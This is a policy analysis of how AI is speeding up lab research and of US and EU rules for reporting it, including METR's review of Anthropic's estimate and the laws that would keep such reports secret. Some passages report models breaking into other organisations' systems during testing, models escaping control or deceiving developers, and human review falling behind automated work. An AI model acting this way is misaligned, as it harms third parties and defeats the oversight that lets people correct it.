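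METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have supplied 0.8 of the increase. Without that extra help the rate would be 1.2, so the help makes Anthropic about 1.7 times faster (2 ÷ 1.2). For METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to it in late 2025. It saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent research from speeding up further over the next year.

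The 80% is the weakest of these numbers, and public data suggest another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of short posts begun in 2024, responds to METR's findings by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in much the same way in late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

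If that is right, the acceleration METR measured is real, but AI caused much less of it and it may not continue. To check this, an outsider would probably need to know how much of Anthropic's recent improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from other changes, which competitors would also like to know.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the evidence could help rivals. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

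Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the parts of METR's reasoning that depend on it. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached an estimate of 1.4 or 2.5 from the same material, so even a trusted summary is a poor substitute for the evidence.

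AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, omitting both the range around the estimate and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR did correct one misleading impression through its access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

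METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version left out doubts about a factor of 2 that were in the private version, and it is hard to see how those doubts could have helped a rival build a better model. Concern about competitors may justify hiding experimental results, but it does not explain why the public version was more confident than the private one.

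### Should the figures be public?

OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, because the public can't debate how to govern a technology whose development it can't see. The IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), also calls for companies to share information on research automation publicly and for Congress to pass transparency legislation. It argues that policymakers need more than open letters and companies' private studies to judge the risks.

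The best argument for publication is that outsiders find mistakes. Naam used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to challenge popular forecasts, Grendel1209 noticed that experiments had not kept pace with AI use, and nostalgebraist proposed a cause that METR's headline number cannot rule out. These critics may be wrong, but a small government office receiving the same figures in confidence might never hear their objections. Publication also makes it harder for a company to tell officials one thing and the public another.

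A rule requiring all reported information to be public would not have produced the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers. Labs would fight to exclude such material from the rule, or describe it too vaguely to be useful. If the material were published anyway, and Anthropic is right about its value, some of the warning time would be lost. Chan and colleagues and Toner and colleagues both allow for sensitive material to be shared only with government. OpenAI supports mandatory publication but says its own openness must be balanced against security and proprietary information, without saying who should decide that balance.

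Much of the disagreement would go away if the public kept receiving estimates of labs' acceleration while officials examined the evidence in confidence. Anthropic has already allowed METR to publish a figure for its acceleration, with a range and a guess at AI's part in it, so labs can hardly claim that such a figure must stay secret. The case for confidentiality is much stronger for the experiments and training details that would show whether the estimate is right. However, a lab that can report privately to government might stop publishing what it now publishes voluntarily, so a confidential scheme would also need to require a minimum of public reporting.

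## What have AI reporting rules required so far, and did labs comply?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a lab to report how much AI is speeding up its research. The reporting rules governments have adopted or proposed since 2023 mostly cover large training runs, dangerous abilities and accidents. It is hard to tell whether labs complied, because the reports are usually secret, and some of the rules lapsed early or have yet to take effect.

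| Rule | What a lab files | When | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Training plans, security measures, safety test results, large computing clusters | On an ongoing basis | Commerce Department | Nothing required |
| Proposed US rule (2024) | Large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answers to questions | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Nothing required |
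| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual report on incidents, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, among other things | Incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |
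| EU AI Act | Notice of a model above a compute threshold; technical documents; serious incidents | Within two weeks; on request; without undue delay | European Commission's AI Office | List of the models concerned |

### The 2023 order and the rule that never followed

President Biden created the first compulsory scheme in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and collect information about it, for national defence. The order covered companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

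The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel companies to report, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran a pilot survey that year. BIS did not publish who responded or what they reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies complied. Companies may have had little to report, because by outside estimates none released a model above the threshold until early 2025, although the order also covered companies that were only planning one.

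In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies report each quarter whether they planned a training run above 10²⁶ calculations, or a cluster above a set capacity, within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

These notices would have given BIS one of a lab's most valuable secrets, the timing of its next large model, months before release. The secrecy clause of the Defense Production Act would have covered them. But they would not have included how much of the research AI was doing.

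Opponents argued that Biden had stretched a law meant for defence production to cover software companies, and the Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and BIS had not yet finalised its rule. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration's new priorities are winning the AI race with China and removing regulation it considers burdensome. Labs deciding whether to build a costly internal reporting system will take into account how easily a president ended the previous reporting requirement.

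### California's first year

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its full requirements apply to labs that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These labs must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

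These summaries are the closest American counterpart to a report on research automation, since automation happens through internal use, but they could easily omit it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A lab could find that its research had doubled in speed, conclude that none of these dangers had grown, and file a summary that doesn't mention the speedup. A summary can also be worded more confidently than the assessment behind it, as Anthropic's public risk report was in August.

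The summaries are kept fairly secret. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The anonymised annual report will cover safety incidents, not the summaries, so the public will get no aggregate information on internal use.

Even the incident reports may miss a lot. In 2026 several labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic alone, besides incidents at OpenAI and Meta. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also qualify, but not if a test was designed to provoke that behaviour. So a lab whose model hacked another organisation's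 server might not have to report it to the state, depending on the details. In September a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models. If the coalition is right, full compliance with SB 53 might not have solved that problem.

Outsiders know about compliance only from what the law makes public. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for, which would breach SB 53. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation because the framework was public, but nobody outside the Office of Emergency Services could check a lab against a confidential summary. Duball reports in *White House,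 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also cites the law in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but the act gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Labs' duties under the act begin on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315. The sponsors of the three laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

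The EU AI Act applies to more models, because its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a tenth of the American one. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and supply technical documents on request. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

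An accompanying code of practice addresses research automation more directly. Labs that sign it must consider whether their most capable models can automate AI research, among other abilities, and send a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. The reports could describe what a model can do in research, but they do not have to include how much faster the lab's research has become. Most of the duties also apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

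Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, to ask only for data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces what a thief could steal, but it makes early warning harder, because that depends on comparing this quarter's figure with those of two years ago. The Act does not require the Commission to publish the reports, so outsiders know which labs signed the code but little about what those labs have filed.

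### Voluntary federal arrangements in 2026

After revoking Biden's order, the federal government relied on agreements. In May 2026 CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI (then called CAISI), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites these agreements. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a classified, voluntary assessment of models' hacking abilities and a process for choosing "trusted partners" to get early access to new models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. As far as public documents show, the government doesn't ask for figures on research automation under either arrangement.

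The White House then wrote a framework for overseeing advanced models and shared it only with the companies. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, contrasted this secrecy with banking, where outsiders can find out what counts as a violation. The group announced that more than two dozen organisations had asked the White House on 9 September to publish the framework.

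They object to the rules being secret, whereas labs want secrecy for their own figures. Hiding compute figures protects a lab from its rivals, but hiding the rules doesn't, and it stops Congress and the public from judging whether a lab met them. The rules also seem to be enforced, since ARI asserts that the administration regularly prevents releases of new models on criteria it has not specified. A confidential reporting scheme could keep every filing secret and still publish its questions, definitions and thresholds.

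On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The reports go no further than the committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that Trump planned to appoint someone to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. Unless these people receive the reports, they will have to rely on what the companies choose to tell them.

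The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which carries a legal risk. Ten days earlier, CNN had reported a proposed class action by four paying users of AI chatbots, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The users allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Labs that worry about such suits have a reason to send sensitive figures to a government office rather than share them with one another.

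Congress had passed nothing binding by the end of September. Its members had proposed a good deal:

- A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would copy much of the state laws' transparency rules, require regular outside audits and give CAISSI $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.
- A second House bill would make labs report dangerous capabilities, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports.
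- Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Other senators wanted the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

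### ARI's plan for quarterly filings

The most detailed proposal for reporting research automation is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects only a handful of companies to meet both thresholds.

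ARI borrows its timetable from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires public companies to file a report every quarter and a prompt notice of major events. A lab would file figures on the automation of its research each quarter. If it discovered a material change in between, it would have four business days to tell the regulator. Under quarterly filing alone, the government might wait months to learn of the change. ARI leaves measurement rules to the regulator, which would have to decide what counts as "material", for example whether a rise in the automated share of some task from 30% to 40% calls for a notice.

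Under ARI's plan, the filings would rest on figures that an examiner can check against a lab's records, such as the share of compute that goes to AI systems working autonomously, in each of four broad categories set by statute. Labs' own estimates, such as how many researchers' worth of work their AI does, would only supplement these figures. This avoids the weakness of staff surveys, but the checkable figures measure automation, so the government would still have to infer how much AI is speeding up research.

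Labs would also report how well people oversee the automated work, including the share of its output that a person examines. Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 pieces of work in one quarter and staff examine 1,000 of them, or 10%. If the agents produce 40,000 the next quarter and staff again examine 1,000, the rate falls to 2.5%. The regulator can then see that oversight is weakening even though the lab hasn't changed its procedures. A rival who saw only the two percentages would learn little about the lab's methods or its next model. ARI would add a test of whether the review is meaningful, such as whether people have time to assess the work and can step in before it feeds into further research.

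The filings would be confidential. To protect the trade secrets in them, ARI relies on exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Labs would publish summaries only of their safety, evaluation and oversight figures, and the government would publish an annual aggregate report. SEC filings, by contrast, are public, and investors, journalists and short sellers read them and look for mistakes. ARI would rely on government examiners instead, who could inspect a lab's internal records if a filing looked wrong.

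This is supervisory use. An examination could lead the regulator to demand more reports or to find that a lab had broken its own safety framework. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and protect good-faith corrections, and it promises that no developer would ever face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". But an honest figure could still bring in examiners, and if they saw an imminent danger, they could provide the grounds for an emergency order halting development. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Labs would therefore still have some motive to report a less alarming number, even though they could not be fined just for reporting an honest one.

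ARI followed up in October with a proposal devoted to this kind of disclosure. It would require major developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

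### How OpenAI's plan differs

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in June. The plan calls recursive self-improvement possibly the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and accepts that policymakers cannot yet see how far it has gone.

| Question | ARI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What would labs report to government? | Compute share of autonomous work, human review and related figures | "Appropriate" measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement |
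| How often? | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | No schedule for the measurements; periodic outside assessments |
| Who would check? | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private ones | Private assessors certified by CAISSI |
| What would the public get? | Annual aggregate report and summaries on safety and oversight | Labs' redacted accounts of how they track progress |
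| Could the government halt a model? | Yes, by emergency order, subject to a court | CAISSI could only recommend changes |
| What would happen to state laws? | States could go further than federal law | Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks |

The two plans are more alike than the table suggests. Both would write reporting into law, send company-level data to the federal government and have someone independent check it. They differ mainly in how much they settle in advance. OpenAI wants CAISSI to develop the measurements with labs, academics and security agencies before anyone relies on them, which is sensible because existing definitions differ so much. But the word "appropriate" leaves open who decides what a lab hands over. If the lab decides, the government, like METR's readers, could get conclusions without most of the evidence.

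OpenAI also limits its proposed incident reports to "deployed models", without making clear whether that includes models used only by its own researchers. ARI defines deployment to include internal use. For research automation, this definition may matter more than the filing schedule.

### Objections to new mandates

Trump argues that AI companies understand they must police themselves and are already doing so. He also told reporters that it was very hard to have someone come in and examine the models because they are so complex. That is a fair reason to doubt that inspectors could judge a model's safety, but a weaker reason not to collect figures that labs already calculate, such as how they divide their compute. Officials would still need people who can interpret those figures, a task that even METR's staff found hard.

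House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that AI moves faster than legislation. He said it had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, whose members had also found it hard to agree. A law that listed 2026's benchmarks would indeed become outdated. To avoid this, ARI proposes setting only broad categories in law, letting the regulator revise the details, and ending the scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it.

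Other opponents fear government control of AI in general. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), the free-market think tank R Street Institute attacks a bill that it believes would bring comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. A quarterly report is a far smaller imposition than a ban. The objection is stronger against ARI's full package, which would combine the filings with emergency powers to stop a lab's work. A sponsor who wanted only early warning could propose the filings without those powers.

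A more practical objection comes from people who favour regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's plan depends on things that did not yet exist in June, including metrics for recursive self-improvement and a supply of certified assessors. Building them would take years, while Congress could override state laws in a day. If Congress acted first, labs would be free of the state rules before there were federal ones to follow.

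Some of the missing pieces have since begun to appear. OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures of automation, and in September California set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors. The automation measures are still immature, as the wide range around METR's estimate for Anthropic showed. The worry about timing also applies beyond OpenAI's plan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws. Congress could avoid a gap in reporting by leaving state laws in force until federal reporting works, but a single national rulebook is part of what OpenAI wants from a federal law.

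## Which US laws could keep the reports secret?

Seven federal provisions could protect some or all of a lab's quarterly report, although Congress wrote none of them for AI research. The two with the heaviest penalties for leaks are the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which covers data collected for official statistics, and Title 13 of the U.S. Code, the Census law. Both also limit the government to statistical use, so if a report showed that a lab's research had tripled in speed, officials could not use it to act against that lab. The other five have lighter penalties and more gaps, and two of them expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them.

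| Provision | What it covers | Who may see it, and for what | Penalty for leaking | FOIA request | Subpoena | Other agencies | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Private business information given to an agency | Officials, for any lawful purpose | None | Blocked | Can succeed | Can obtain it | Committees can obtain it |
| Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets, operations and business figures | Officials, for any lawful purpose | 1 year in prison, a fine and dismissal | Blocked if Exemption 4 applies | Can succeed | Usually can obtain it | Committees usually can |
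| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Information obtained under section 705 | Officials carrying out the act | 1 year, $10,000 or both | Blocked unless the President decides otherwise | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act | Volunteered information on infrastructure security | Officials protecting infrastructure or investigating crimes | 1 year in prison, a fine and dismissal | Blocked | No use in civil cases without consent | For those purposes only | Committees can obtain it |
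| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them | Officials, for cybersecurity and certain serious crimes | Sanctions under agency rules | Blocked | No express bar | For those purposes only | No express bar |
| CIPSEA | Data collected under a pledge of statistical use | Agency staff and sworn agents, for statistics | 5 years, $250,000 or both | Blocked | Blocked at the agency, but not at the company | For statistics only | No exception for Congress |
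| Title 13 | Reports to the Census Bureau | Sworn staff, for statistics | 5 years, a fine or both | Blocked | Blocked, even for the company's own copy | Blocked, with narrow statistical exceptions | No exception for Congress |

### Ordinary business secrecy

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. For 45 years, most courts took "confidential" to mean, roughly, that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Companies had to explain how a rival could use each figure, which sometimes revealed more about the figure than they wanted.

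The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The Court ruled 6–3 against the newspaper, holding that business information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

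The shops had received an assurance, so the justices, by writing "at least", left open whether information submitted without one is still confidential. Under 2019 Justice Department guidance, it can be, if nothing suggested when it was submitted that the government would publish it. A court could reject that guidance, which is the executive branch's reading of the law. An agency collecting reports from labs can avoid the issue by printing a promise of confidentiality on the form.

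A promise of confidentiality would not protect figures that the lab makes public. Anthropic's filing for its share offering revealed how it divided its compute bill between research and customers, so an agency could not use Exemption 4 to withhold the same breakdown in a government report. A more detailed breakdown that the company kept private could still qualify. The agency would have to release any parts of a report that it could reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016 agencies have also had to foresee actual harm from releasing information before withholding it, which brings back some of the old argument about whether disclosure would hurt a company's competitive position. An official's own assessment of a lab is not information "obtained from a person", so Exemption 4 would protect only the parts that revealed the lab's figures, and the agency would need another exemption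 to withhold the rest.

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to, and it sets no penalty for leaks. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets, operations or confidential business figures "to any extent not authorized by law". An official convicted under the Act can be imprisoned for up to a year and must lose their job.

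The phrase "authorized by law" leaves a gap, because a regulation can count as law. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing reports the company had filed about its workforce. The Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure if it rests on a power Congress granted and the agency followed the proper procedure, though the regulations in that case did not meet this test. Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department collect labs' figures and decide by regulation which ones to publish. The department could propose to publish each lab's compute share after a year, consider public comments and adopt the rule. An official who then published the shares would commit no crime. Labs would at least know about the rule in advance and could challenge it in court, which they could not do with a leak.

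### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and a trade secret can be property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) shows how far that protects a company that has handed its secrets to an agency. Monsanto had submitted research data to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to register its pesticides. Congress changed the secrecy rules over the years, so the Supreme Court divided the data by date:

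- Before October 1972 the pesticide law promised no secrecy. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep the data confidential, even though the Trade Secrets Act already existed.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the agency would protect them. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- After September 1978 the law gave notice that the agency could use and disclose much of the data. Companies that submitted data on those terms in return for a registration had no claim.

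An express promise of secrecy in a statute therefore protects labs better than the general criminal law does. If Congress guaranteed secrecy for reports filed in 2027 and then published them in 2029, labs could seek compensation for the lost value of their secrets. But a court would not normally stop the publication, and a lab would have trouble proving what its lead over a competitor had been worth.

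Congress could not be sure of avoiding the problem by announcing in advance that it might publish everything. Monsanto received a licence to sell a dangerous product in exchange for its later data. A lab that must file reports because it develops AI gets no comparable benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special benefit that the government can trade for property. A law that compelled labs to report their methods and allowed the government to publish them would invite a lawsuit on that ground.

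### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 reporting order, remains the quickest way to compel labs to report without a new law. Section 705 (in title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*) lets the President require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the act. These powers cover studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no government body already has adequate data. A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a lab, but its executives could face up to a year in prison, and a court can order the company to comply.

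Section 705(d) forbids officials from publishing or disclosing the information if the company asks for confidential treatment or the President considers it confidential. It doesn't restrict how officials use the information, so they could question a lab about its report, inspect the lab's records and report to the President. This is a large advantage over the statistical laws for early warning.

The protection has a large exception, because the President can release the information by deciding that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The subsection doesn't require notice to the company, a hearing or a reason that anyone outside the government can examine. A lab on bad terms with an administration would have to trust it not to use that power. An official who leaks the information risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison or both, the same maximum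 penalty as for a company that refuses to report.

Section 705 may also lapse within days. The Defense Production Act has always had an expiry date, which Congress moved from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The stopgap spending law then moved it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). On 24 November lawmakers were still discussing another stopgap (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026).

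Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but it let the act lapse in October and November 2025, and for most of a year in 1990 and 1991. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for breaching confidentiality to $100,000. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August the Senate had no companion bill.

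If the act lapsed, section 705(d) might no longer protect the reports already on file. Section 705 lets the President collect information for two years after the act ends, but the termination clause, also in *War and National Defense*, lists the sections that survive and omits section 705. Another section preserves prosecutions for offences committed before the act ends, so it is doubtful whether anyone could be punished under section 705(d) for a later leak. The Trade Secrets Act would still give the reports some protection, but a lab would have lost the specific promise under which it filed them.

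### Information that companies volunteer

Congress has twice tried to encourage companies to share security information by limiting what the government may do with it. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, covers information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of vital systems, such as power grids and computer networks. Officials cannot release the information under FOIA. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. Officials who knowingly disclose it without permission face dismissal and up to a year in prison.

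The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers defensive measures and technical signs of a cyberattack, called cyber-threat indicators. The government may use them for cybersecurity and for a short list of serious threats and crimes. It may not use them to regulate a company's lawful activities, although they can inform general rules on cybersecurity. The U.S. Code also exempts indicators from disclosure under state and local open-records laws. This act, too, runs only to 11 December (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has a clause that continues to protect information companies shared before it expired.

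Very little of a report on research automation would qualify under either law. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and exploited an unknown software flaw, a description of the flaw could be a cyber-threat indicator. The number of human approvals the lab had removed beforehand and the share of its compute used for internal inference would not be. A lab might call its computing clusters critical infrastructure and describe their security under the 2002 act, but the speed of its research does not show whether a cluster can withstand an attack.

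Both laws also rely on companies sharing information voluntarily, so a lab could choose not to disclose its research. The 2002 act does not cover information that an agency obtained using its legal powers. The 2015 act gives no federal body the power to require information or to make a contract conditional on it, according to a clause of the U.S. Code headed "Anti-tasking restriction". These laws could supplement quarterly reporting by protecting details of a particular attack, but they could not be the basis for the reporting itself.

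### CIPSEA and the Census law

CIPSEA, now in title 44 of the U.S. Code (*Public Printing and Documents*), lets an agency pledge to a respondent (the company filing the report) that it will use the data only for statistics. The agency's officers, employees and agents must keep to the pledge. Any of them who knowingly and wilfully gives the data to a person or agency not entitled to it commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The maximum prison term under the Trade Secrets Act is one year.

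"Agents" are outsiders, such as contractors or university researchers, who work on the data under an agreement. They may do only statistical work, and they face the same penalties as staff. A statistical agency could bring in experts on AI training as agents to decide whether two labs had counted internal inference in the same way.

Before CIPSEA, the strength of an agency's confidentiality pledge often depended on what other law supported it. The White House's *Implementation Guidance for Title V of the E-Government Act* describes agencies that made such pledges without strong legal authority. Some agencies had their own statutes. For example, *Confidential nature of information furnished Bureau*, an older section of the U.S. Code, limits the use of confidential statistics given to the Bureau of Foreign and Domestic Commerce to the purpose for which companies supplied them, and lets only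 sworn employees examine individual reports. CIPSEA made one strong pledge available across the executive branch.

Title 13 gives the Census Bureau an older version of CIPSEA's protection. Only sworn staff may see an individual report, the bureau may not publish anything that identifies the company, and a leak carries up to five years in prison. Title 13 is stronger than CIPSEA in one respect, because it also protects the copy of a report that a company keeps in its own files. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), local governments wanted the bureau's address lists to challenge their population counts. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not get the lists through FOIA or as evidence in a lawsuit.

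### Why an agency could not act on one alarming report

Suppose five labs file under CIPSEA, and only Lab E has tripled its speed. A statistician at the agency may phone Lab E to ask whether its figure of 3 is a mistake, because checking data is part of producing statistics. If Lab E confirms the figure, she may include it in an industry average, and the agency may publish that average if nobody can work out any lab's figure from it.

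She may not tell the officials who test AI models that Lab E is the one to examine. As enacted, the *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002) classifies any "administrative, regulatory, law enforcement, adjudicatory, or other purpose" as nonstatistical if it affects the rights, privileges or benefits of an identifiable respondent. Inspecting Lab E, demanding more documents from it or ordering it to delay a model would all count. If she knew the rule and passed on the name anyway, she could go to prison.

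The confidentiality section has no exception for emergencies or national security, so her superiors could not lift the restriction by deciding that the matter was urgent. They could ask Lab E for permission, since the law allows other uses with the respondent's informed consent and the approval of the agency's head. A lab that wanted help might agree. The government would most need to reach a lab that expected an order to slow down, but that lab would have strong reason to refuse.

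The agency also could not reclassify the report after reading it, because a statistical agency must announce any possible non-statistical use of information before collecting it. It could run a second, supervisory survey with that warning attached, but Lab E would then know that an honest answer might lead to supervisory action.

The one remaining lawful route is for the agency to publish the average and for a regulator with separate powers to respond by questioning all five labs. That would work well if every lab were speeding up. If only one were, the average might not worry anyone, and the statistician could not hint that there was cause for concern.

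Congress meant the law to work this way. It found that confidentiality pledges assure respondents that their data "will not be used against such individuals or organizations in any agency action", and that falling trust makes statistics less accurate and less complete. Statistical secrecy gives the government a better chance of learning the true figure but prevents it from using that figure for most other purposes.

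### Could an AI testing centre use the pledge?

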